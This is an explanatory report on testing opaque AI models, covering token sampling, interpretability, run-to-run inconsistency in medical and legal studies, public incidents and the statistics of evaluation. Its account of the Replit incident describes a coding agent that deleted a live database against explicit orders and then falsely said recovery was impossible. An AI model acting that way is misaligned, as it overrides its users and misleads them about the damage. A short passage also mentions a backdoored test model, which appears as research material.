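# Establishing how reliable and predictable opaque AI models are through systematic evaluation

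## How conventional software and large AI models differ as things to test

Systematic evaluation of an AI model means running it on many inputs under recorded conditions, scoring the outputs, and using the scores to estimate how the model will behave in use. Engineers test ordinary software in much the same way, but they can also get evidence by reading the rules that the program follows, because people wrote those rules.

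Unlike conventional software, large AI models, such as the language models behind chat assistants, don't run on rules written by programmers. Developers train them by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and nobody decides what each number should mean. A model is opaque if nobody can trace its outputs to rules a person can read, even with access to all its internal numbers. Anyone who wants to rely on such a model has to depend far more on testing than they would with conventional software, and how much testing can establish is still an open question.

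### A refund rule in ordinary code

Take a shop that wants to automate its refunds. The owner states the requirement: a customer who returns an unused item within 30 days of delivery gets the money back. A programmer then writes a specification, which settles what that sentence leaves loose. Delivery day counts as day 0, and day 30 still qualifies. The code follows:

```
if item_unused and days_since_delivery < 30:
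    approve the refund
else:
    refuse the refund
```

A tester tries an unused item on day 12, expecting an approval, and then on day 45, expecting a refusal. Both tests pass. Months later, a customer returns an unused kettle on day 30, gets a refusal and complains. An engineer traces the same facts through the code. The item is unused, but 30 is not less than 30, so the program takes the "else" branch. The specification includes day 30, so the comparison should have been "less than or equal to". The engineer changes that one comparison, adds a test for day 30, and does regression testing, which means rerunning the old tests to check that the repair broke nothing else.

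The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects makers of medical-device software to keep this chain in writing. Its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) defines a specification as a document that states requirements, and calls for manufacturers to confirm that they can trace every software requirement back to the requirements for the whole system. Later FDA guidance replaces only one section of that document.

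Conventional software can also be hard to check. According to the 2002 guidance, even short programs can be very hard to understand, and branching can hide a defect until long after release. Most programs are too complex to test exhaustively. When FDA analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998, it attributed 242 of them to software, and in 192 of those the defect was introduced by a change made after the product went on sale. Timing can also cause failures that are hard to reproduce. If two refund requests for one order arrive at the same instant, both may pass the check before either payout is recorded, and an engineer who reruns the case may never see it happen again.

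The pass on day 12 didn't guarantee anything about day 30 either, but the engineer could look for the fault in the code. FDA traces the vast majority of software problems to errors in design and development, and even the double payout results from a few lines that check and record in the wrong way. A tester can also read the code to see which inputs it handles in the same way. Days 0 to 29 all take the same branch, so for this rule a test of one day covers the rest, and the boundary should be tested separately.

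### The same request in a language model

Suppose the shop now replaces the program with an assistant built on a language model, and a customer types "refund order please". *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through this request with deliberately small numbers.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model then puts the tokens through a long series of multiplications and additions, multiplying by numbers called weights, which were set during training. In one recurring step, called attention, each position in the text draws in information from earlier positions, so the last position ends up with a list of numbers reflecting the whole request. In the toy example, that list has two entries, 1.0 and 0.5.

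Next the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. The token for looking up the order has the weights 2.0 and 1.0, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The probability of the token for looking up the order is 12.182 / 19.125, or 0.637. Before this step, the model divides all the scores by the temperature setting. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens.

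| Possible next token | Score | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | -1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software around the model then picks one token, usually by drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1.0, the assistant looks up the order if the draw is below 0.637 and escalates the case if it is between 0.637 and 0.839. About one run in fifty would open with a denial. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next one. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of 20 tokens. If the assistant is an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in several steps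 with tools such as a database, one different token early on can lead to a different action.

Chance explains only part of the difference. Software can skip the random draw and always take the top-scoring token. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the arithmetic before the draw gives the same result each time if the weights, the input and the numerical conditions stay fixed. In live services they often don't, which is one reason repeated runs differ. Even without the random draw, a model is still opaque. The shop would get "look up the order" every time but wouldn't know why that token scored 2.5, or what it would have scored if the customer had written "money back".

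### Looking for the rule in the weights

An engineer with the weights can list every multiplication behind the 2.5, which is in one sense a complete answer, but 30 days appears nowhere in that list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. The paper surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour.

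One obstacle is that a single neuron, the smallest unit in the network, often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so nobody can label each neuron with its job. Researchers may also find one internal pathway that contributes to an answer without being able to tell how many others do. Most methods for tracing such pathways explain the choice of only one token, which leaves long answers and chains of actions largely unexplained. The finest-grained methods can also need too much computing power to be practical for the largest models. Barez and colleagues regard these as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers.

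A network's weights can sometimes hold a readable rule. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote out the weights of a small network that plays the bat-and-ball game Breakout. Two AI models then translated those weights into ordinary Python code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But Astra had designed a strategy before encoding it, and used only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights, whereas a network that learns the game by training uses nearly all of them.

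Astra recovered much less from networks trained in the usual way. On three games that Goworek and colleagues built or trained themselves, it worked out the layout of the board from the weights but mostly missed how the game worked. In Whac-A-Mole, it concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, but the player actually has to choose the "do nothing" action to hit it. The team also gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra identified the tampered model in all 10 runs but never found the keyword. This was a three-day project with few runs per task, so the exact scores may not be reliable. Still, a refund rule is much more like the keyword Astra missed than the board layouts it recovered.

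Developers can also train a model to be more readable from the start. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) concerns language models whose training forces most weights to zero. The researchers wrote a short explanation of when each non-zero weight should be active, then checked it on fresh data. They found that individual weights appear interpretable, but these models have only tens of thousands of non-zero weights and keep only some ability to model language.

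Older expert systems displayed their reasoning as explicit rules, as Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) observe in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. Testers can ask a language model to explain an answer, but it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation can differ from the process that produced the answer.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff traced a harmless fault in a model. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff eventually noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". They then compared training outputs with and without creature words. The reward for that personality, a score that training uses to favour some outputs over others, favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The habit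 had also spread to answers given without the personality.

The shop's engineer fixed the refund program by changing one comparison. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and also showed the habit, so staff added an instruction to its prompt. OpenAI diagnosed the habit by counting words in outputs, which is testing rather than reading the weights, and the diagnosis depended on user traffic and training records that only OpenAI holds.

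A customer of a closed service has far less to work with. Such services often give no access to the model's internal activity, and they can hide the model version or how the provider batches requests. Companies have also become less open by one measure. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average developer scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use the models after release. The 2025 edition changed its criteria, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

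### Deciding what counts as a pass

Every test needs a test oracle, a way to determine whether the output is right. For the refund program, the oracle was a single word, "approve" or "refuse". *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) lists four properties of language models that make an oracle hard to write: open-ended outputs, several valid answers to one input, strong dependence on context, and variation between runs. "Your refund is on its way" and "Approved, expect the money by Friday" might both be correct, while an equally fluent sentence promising a refund on day 45 is wrong.

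*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness for agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a range of outputs can be acceptable. The pass criterion must accept harmless variation but still reject errors such as the promise on day 45.

The older methods are still useful. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) recommends using traditional and new methods together, each where it works best. In the shop, the database lookup and the payment code are still ordinary programs, so ordinary tests suit them.

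### Four words that are easy to confuse

Reliability is how dependably a system does its intended job, given a definition of failure and the conditions of use. A refrigerator is reliable if it keeps milk cold all summer in a normal kitchen, and warming up during a power cut does not count as a failure.

Consistency means getting the same result when the same input is run again under the same conditions. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms three times in a row for a person who weighs 65 is consistent but inaccurate.

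A system is robust if it performs equally well when its input or surroundings change in ways that should not matter. For example, a robust front-door lock turns as easily in winter as in summer.

Predictability is how well someone can tell in advance where a system will succeed and fail. An old car that never starts below freezing is unreliable in winter but predictable, so its owner can check the forecast and take the bus.

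*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability more broadly, as the extent to which people can anticipate the "validity indicators" of an AI ecosystem, now or in the future. A validity indicator is a measurable outcome such as correctness or safety, and an ecosystem is one or more AI systems together with their users and tasks. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all succeed 62.5% of the time. Success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is for the first system, on fog for the second, and on both for the next two. For the last two, it follows no simple pattern in either condition. All six have the same average score, but a passenger could use the first one safely by avoiding winding roads.

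The paper also turns the idea into a quantity, which in its simplest form is:

unpredictability = the smallest average of S(p, v) that any allowed predictor can achieve

Here p is the predictor's stated probability of success for one case, v is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), and S is a penalty for being wrong, such as the squared difference between p and v. Suppose a system succeeds 70% of the time and nothing distinguishes the cases where it succeeds from those where it fails. The best possible forecast is 0.7 every time, and the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, so the measure is only useful alongside the success rate. The result also depends on which predictors are allowed and what information they have about each case.

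A predictor of when a model will fail suits opaque models because it can learn from a record of past successes and failures, without anyone reading the weights. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that when a delivery robot fails, explaining the failure afterwards matters less than whether anyone could have predicted it. The paper adds that general-purpose models give a further reason to prioritise predictability, because no single specification exists to check them against.

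### What a reliability claim has to state

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, a range of operating conditions and evidence. "The assistant is 95% accurate" is not yet a reliability claim because it includes none of these.

For the shop, the definition of failure would include giving a refund on day 45 and refusing one on day 30. It should probably also include bad conduct that leads to a correct result, such as opening another customer's account to find the delivery date. The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions the claim covers, perhaps English requests through the website's chat window, for orders under $200, with the order database working. The evidence is the record of tests before launch and monitoring afterwards.

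Evidence of this kind goes out of date. Pan and colleagues ask anyone who changes the model, the prompt, the policy or a tool to document the change and retest whatever it affects. The shop's engineer had to do the same after changing one comparison, but could read the code to see what else the change might affect. After a model update, the shop has no code to read and has to use judgement to choose what to retest.

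## What people lose when outputs vary: cases and surveys

When a language model handles refund requests, two customers with identical claims can get different answers, and at least one of those answers is wrong. A model can also make the same mistake every time. If it refuses every return on day 30, when customers are still owed a refund, all of them lose money. News stories and surveys tend to call both problems "unreliability", although the two cause different kinds of harm.

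### Users cannot tell when to check

When an assistant's answers vary, the user has no simple rule for avoiding the bad ones. One good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good, so the user has to check every answer or accept some risk.

*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 real descriptions of symptoms from an online community. The models were asked whether each person needed emergency care, an ordinary doctor's visit or no treatment, and their answers were compared with those two doctors had agreed on. Each model got each description ten times, with nothing carried over between runs. For 20 of the 45 cases, o4-mini-high gave the right advice in some runs and the wrong advice in others. Only two cases were emergencies, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode recommended emergency care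 for one of them in just 7 of 10 runs, so a patient who asked only once might not have been told to seek it.

Kopka and colleagues found no clear trend over time. GPT-5.2 was more consistent than GPT-5, but the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave mixed advice on only 5 cases, partly because it got 22 others wrong every time. The most accurate model, o1-mini, was right in 74% of runs.

Users also can't safely assume that a model that answers one type of question consistently will do the same with another. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* tested recent models on thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. All four gave consistent answers between sessions to about 93–94% of single-choice questions. On multiple-choice questions, the figure fell to 84% for ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking and 72% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

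### Developers lose the simple regression test

After the shop's engineer repaired the refund program, rerunning the old tests could show that the repair had made one of them fail. In traditional software, a newly failing test indicates that something got worse. *CASPER* (2026), which proposes a way to choose regression tests for systems built on language models, explains that with a language model the same test might have failed without any change. If each of 200 tests passes 98% of the time, an unchanged system will fail about four of them on an average run.

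The test's scorer can vary too. Many developers use a second language model as a judge, for instance to decide which of two answers is better. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran such a judge without changing anything, and 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed. The paper infers, but did not test, that a team must repeat the run to tell newly failing prompts from ordinary run-to-run variation. It picked two models that were nearly equal, and expects less variation when one model is plainly better.

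A steady total score can hide changes in individual answers. In *Performance of large language models*, GPT-3.5 took a 335-question practice exam in radiation and cancer biology five times. It got 208 answers right on the first attempt and 201 on the second, but 80 of its answers changed between the two. Outputs can also vary much less. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, any two of three runs agreed on at least 95% of 408 classifications.

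*CASPER* recommends tracking groups of closely related test cases. A group of day-30 refund requests, for example, would be small enough to reveal a specific fault but large enough that one unlucky run would not distort the result.

Once a team knows that something broke, it still has to reproduce the failure. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, that means controlling, replaying or at least recording the random elements of a run, and current testing frameworks offer little help.

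### Organisations risk treating like cases differently

A Virginia judge once settled a child-custody dispute by tossing a coin, and the state's supreme court removed him from the bench. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, compare language models to that judge. They took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, condensed each to five paragraphs and changed the names. They then asked three models which side should win, sending each model the same text for each case 20 times at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance from word choice.

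GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each gave answers favoring different sides across runs on more than two fifths of the questions. A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in how they weighed the arguments. The questions were hard by design, and the models' answers matched the actual court's decision only 46% to 54% of the time.

In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the easier legal task of deciding whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. In one part of the experiment, the researchers sent 30 such questions unchanged 12 times each.

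| Model | Legal task | Times asked | Questions with more than one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 500 split appeals | 20 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 500 split appeals | 20 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 500 split appeals | 20 | 50.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 contract questions | 12 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 contract questions | 12 | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30 contract questions | 12 | 20.0% |

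The newer models may be more consistent, but the tasks differ too much for these figures to show it. Consistency alone also wouldn't tell a law firm which model to use. Gemini 3.5 Flash never changed an answer, yet it got 5 of the 30 questions wrong all 12 times. GPT-5.6 Terra changed its answer on 6 questions but was wrong every time on only 2. A firm using Gemini would treat similar contracts alike, but in some cases it would get all of them wrong.

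Human decision makers also treat similar cases differently. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed much more than models did on legal judgments, even when the models came from different families and received different prompts. This weakens any comparison of models with an imaginary, perfectly consistent court. However, people are less surprised when two experts disagree than when one expert contradicts himself. *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* tested whether individual models contradict themselves by asking them for opinions on medical liability. In 5 of 27 groups of requests, the same model reached conflicting conclusions, mostly in the most complex cases.

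### Auditors cannot repeat the decision, and customers cannot argue with it

If a shop's old refund program refused a request, an auditor can rerun it, get the same refusal and trace the cause. If the shop uses a language model instead, the second run may approve the refund. The auditor then has to work out whether the first answer resulted from random sampling, came from an older version of the model or was logged incorrectly.

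*A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* warns that users can't always see the model updates that change results for identical prompts. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared chatbots' answers to 12 clinical scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought the advice closer to medical guidelines and others took it further away. The chatbot versions had changed in the meantime, so this isn't strictly inconsistency, but an auditor who tests a chatbot a year later may still get different answers from the ones users received.

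How an agent reaches a result can matter as much as the result itself. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that varying sequences of actions make compliance harder to audit. Suppose a refund agent checks the customer's identity before opening the account in one run and afterwards in another. Both runs may end with the correct refund, but only the first follows the shop's privacy policy.

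The customer who was refused is in a worse position than the auditor. The old program applied a written rule that the customer could dispute, but a language model doesn't. A second run that approves the refund would show that the facts didn't require a refusal, but the shop could answer with a third run that refuses again. People who know to ask twice also gain an advantage over those who accept the first answer. Good logs would show what the model received and produced, but not why it produced that output. The studies of repeated questions counted changed answers rather than failed appeals, so they don't show how many people this affects.

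### Three famous failures

The cases that people cite most often as proof of AI's unreliability are mainly about error.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

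Moffatt's loss came from wrong advice and the airline's refusal to honor it. The evidence was a screenshot of one answer, and nothing in the decision suggests that another customer would have got a different one. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, so it may not have been a language model.

In the second case, the consulting firm Deloitte Australia wrote the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), which compared a government IT system with the policy and business rules behind it. As Paoli (2025) reported in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, the welfare-law researcher Chris Rudge became suspicious when he read that a law professor had written a book outside her field. The book did not exist, and the review contained other invented references and a made-up quotation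 from a court judgment.

A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used tools based on GPT-4o. According to Accounting Times, the firm did not confirm whether AI had caused the mistakes. Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter to the department and accepted that it had not followed appropriate review processes. The firm refunded A$97,587 of its A$440,000 contract, according to an Australian Greens (2025) press release describing evidence given to a Senate hearing.

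This was also an error, and Deloitte failed to check the references. Every reader of the July version saw the same false ones. Running the model again might have produced real references, but Deloitte would still have needed to look them up.

In the third case, in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building with it. SaaStr, Lemkin's community for software founders, lost access to records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. By its account, the agent kept changing code when Lemkin had forbidden it, despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The app's test and live versions shared one database. The agent then generated a false statement that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin later recovered it.

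The agent also generated messages about having panicked, but any model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence of what went wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases.

Variation in the agent's outputs may have contributed, but nobody reran the session to check, and the repeated violations suggest more than a single unlucky output. The agent ignored an instruction and had enough access to do serious damage. Separate databases would have protected the live records however often the agent ignored instructions.

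### What people say worries them

The largest survey on the subject is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (Huang and colleagues, 2026). During one week in December 2025, 80,508 users of the company's assistant Claude, in 159 countries, answered questions from an automated interviewer. One question was whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude sorted the replies into categories, and a reply could fall into more than one. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and human autonomy at 21.9%.

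The category covered invented facts, inaccuracy, fake citations and the burden of checking. It did not separately count answers that change between runs, so the survey can't show how many people worry about variation. It does suggest that users find checking a burden. Across the whole interview, 37% described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and 79% of those had experienced it themselves or seen it directly. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliability first-hand, though lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits for decision-making.

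The interviewees already found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns. Concerns ranked differently when Anthropic showed Americans a list of 20 possible harms and asked which ones worried them. Job loss came first with 64%, followed by dependence on AI for thinking with 56% and misinformation with 52%. The interviews therefore don't establish that unreliability is the public's main concern about AI.

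In a survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 38% of agent developers gave top priority to core technical performance, a category that combines reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work. Compliance was the top priority for 17%. Many teams dealt with unreliability by limiting what their agents could do, such as by letting them read data but not change it. These limits reduce the harm from a bad run, but they also prevent the agent from doing some of the work it was meant to take over.

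*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports six main challenges that developers of software-engineering agents described between February and May 2026, including unreliable evaluation signals and instability after model updates. Most of the developers worked at large technology companies, and all described agents they had built or shipped themselves. Early in the year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concluded that even leading agents were still unreliable enough to hamper deployment in many settings.

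### When variety is useful

In brainstorming or fiction, people often repeat a request because they want a different answer, as when someone asks for ten café names. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a consistent sequence of actions may be less desirable in open-ended creative work, and suggest that evaluators can leave this kind of consistency out of the score there.

Variety can occasionally help with factual questions as well. Kopka and colleagues combined the ten answers to each medical case in several ways. Choosing the least urgent advice raised accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points, because the models usually recommended too much care. Taking the most common answer didn't help. Choosing the least urgent advice could be dangerous in practice, since one mistaken reassurance would override nine correct warnings. The test included only two emergencies, too few to show how often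 that would happen.

A lawyer might also treat a split between runs as a sign that a case is close. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results give only modest support for this. All three models gave changing answers on 24 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 or so expected if their instability had been unrelated. But most of the instability was particular to one model, so a split may have more to do with the model than with how close the case is.

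In all of these uses, someone sees several answers and chooses between them. The customer waiting for a refund gets one.

### Why none of this gives a failure rate

Chatbots' correct answers don't make the news, and without a count of them, the Air Canada case could be one failure in a hundred conversations or one in ten million. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident stories to classify the causes of failures, but not to calculate failure rates. Calculating a rate would require a record of exposure, such as the number of tasks, hours of use or calls to a tool, and organisations seldom publish one.

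The shortage of well-known cases of harm from variation is poor evidence that variation is harmless, because such harm is hard to notice. The false references in Deloitte's review came to light because a specialist happened to read the right passage. Harm from variation is even harder to notice, since a customer who gets one refusal has no reason to suspect that a second request would have succeeded.

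Surveys can show how many people report a problem, but not how often it happens. In Anthropic's study, 26.7% of users raised a concern, and that figure would be the same whether each of them had met one false citation or fifty. Studies that repeat questions can give rates, but only for the questions researchers chose. Lawyers' usual work differs from the 500 appeals that divided the judges, and few patients have symptoms like the two emergencies in Kopka's set. Estimating how often a deployed system fails requires records of its ordinary use, including the times when nothing went wrong.

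## What testing can establish in theory

Suppose a shop's AI assistant has handled 3,000 refund requests in a row without an error, but nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. Philosophers disagree about whether this record is a good enough reason to believe the next answer. If it is, statistics can show how low a failure rate the record supports.

### Trust without an explanation

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without knowing how the algorithm produced it. On this view, which Durán calls computational reliabilism, the belief is justified if the algorithm is reliable. A reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time and that people built and maintained using "reliability indicators", such as technical measurements, scientific practices and expert judgement. The rival view, transparency,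 is that the belief is justified only if people can see how the algorithm got from input to output.

Durán compares an algorithm to a microscope. Scientists trust a microscope for reasons that don't depend on any single image. Its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, and other scientists know enough to reject a bad observation.

The bioethicist Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. They relied on evidence that the drugs worked. By the same reasoning, a well-tested opaque model could deserve as much trust as a well-tested drug. But the comparison is imperfect because every aspirin tablet contains the same active molecule as the tablets in the trials, whereas a provider can replace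 a model after it has been tested.

Durán doesn't think a good score alone justifies believing a model's output. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photos to separate people convicted of or wanted for crimes from people with no convictions. It was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the first result reflected a real pattern in the photos. Durán still holds that nobody would be justified in believing the network's classification of a face, because facial traits alone are no grounds for calling someone a criminal.

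So the shop's 3,000 clean requests would be one indicator among several. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), an earlier paper about computer simulations, discussed four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge.

### Why a good score may not be enough

Reliabilism matters most in practice if opaque models can do something that readable ones can't. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they usually can't, and calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. US courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes,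 is equally accurate. The long form also makes errors more likely. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one.

Readable models can also help people improve their data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements, because the team found problems in the records and false assumptions about how the data arose.

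Rudin disputes the premise that people must accept opacity to get accuracy. Her argument does not refute the idea that a good record can justify belief. A reliabilist can reply that her evidence is strongest for structured data, such as ages and counts of past crimes. She accepts that some high-stakes uses might require a black box, although she had not encountered one. A list of three rules cannot interpret every message a customer might write. The shop could still follow part of her advice by having the language model extract the delivery date and an ordinary program apply the 30-day rule.

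*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) raises a different objection, that even one false positive or false negative could be too many in a high-stakes decision. Durán's reliable algorithm is right most of the time, which still allows such errors. The reliabilist can demand a higher success rate when the stakes are higher, but that answer works only if somebody can show that a system meets the higher rate.

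Another premise is that a model with a good test score will behave well in use. Developers usually calculate the score on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets their starting weights. They then ran stress tests, using inputs designed to probe behaviour that matters in practice. Models with equivalent held-out scores behaved differently on these tests. They found evidence of underspecification in every application they studied, including medical imaging and predictions from health records.

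Suppose that in the shop's old records, every customer with a late return apologised. A model that compares dates would get the same score on those records as a model whose answers depend on the apology, so the shop couldn't tell from the score which one it had. If customers stopped apologising, only the model that compares dates would still work.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the training data rewards the wrong clue. For example, a model came to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions in some training photos. Identically trained models should all share that kind of defect, but with underspecification they can fail in different ways.

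A reliabilist can reply that the held-out score was too narrow a record and that the indicators should include stress tests, which D'Amour and colleagues also recommend. The shop's 3,000 requests are also better evidence than a held-out score because they come from real use of one particular model. However, that record would not carry over to a retrained model with the same score, and stress tests can reveal only the differences that somebody thought to test.

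### The rule of three

How much do 3,000 clean requests show? Assume that every request has the same probability of failure, *p*, and that one result has no effect on another. The probability that *n* requests all succeed is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

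When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result, called the rule of three, means that after *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time to score them by hand, at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | half an hour |
| 300 | about 1% | 5 hours |
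| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 50 hours |
| 300,000 | about 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 hours |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A perfect assistant would pass all 300 trials, but one that fails on 0.5% of requests would also pass them all about 22% of the time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would then need around 470 trials to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%.

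If the shop's assistant handles 3,000 test requests without a failure, that supports a claim that it fails on no more than about 1 request in 1,000. That rate may be good enough for refunds on kettles, but at a million requests a year it would still allow up to about 1,000 wrong decisions.

### Error bars on a score

Most tests do produce failures. Suppose the assistant gets 160 of 200 test questions right, a score of 80%. A different set of 200 questions would probably have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, and measures the uncertainty with the standard error:

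standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.5 points, in each direction. The assistant's score on the whole population of questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate the same problem into several languages. If the assistant misunderstands the passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong. Suppose the shop's 200 questions are 40 requests, each worded five ways, and the assistant always gets all five wordings right or all five wrong. The shop then has only 40 independent results, and the error bar grows from 5.5 to 12.4 points.

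Real benchmarks usually fall between these extremes. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to calculate standard errors that account for related questions. These were 1.10 times as large as the simple standard errors on the reading test RACE-H, 1.88 times on the multilingual mathematics test MGSM and 3.05 times on the reading test DROP. The largest factor would widen the shop's error bar to about 17 points.

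Asking each question several times reduces the variance of a model's average score (the square of its standard error), but only up to a point. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does. Four answers per question halve the variance compared with one answer, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

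The same arithmetic applies when the shop compares two assistants. If one scores 80% and the other 84% on separate sets of 200 questions, the error bar on the difference is about 7.5 points, so the 4-point lead could easily be chance. Giving both assistants the same questions and comparing their scores question by question usually narrows the error bar, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the error bar would shrink to about 5.3 points, which is still too wide to show which assistant is better.

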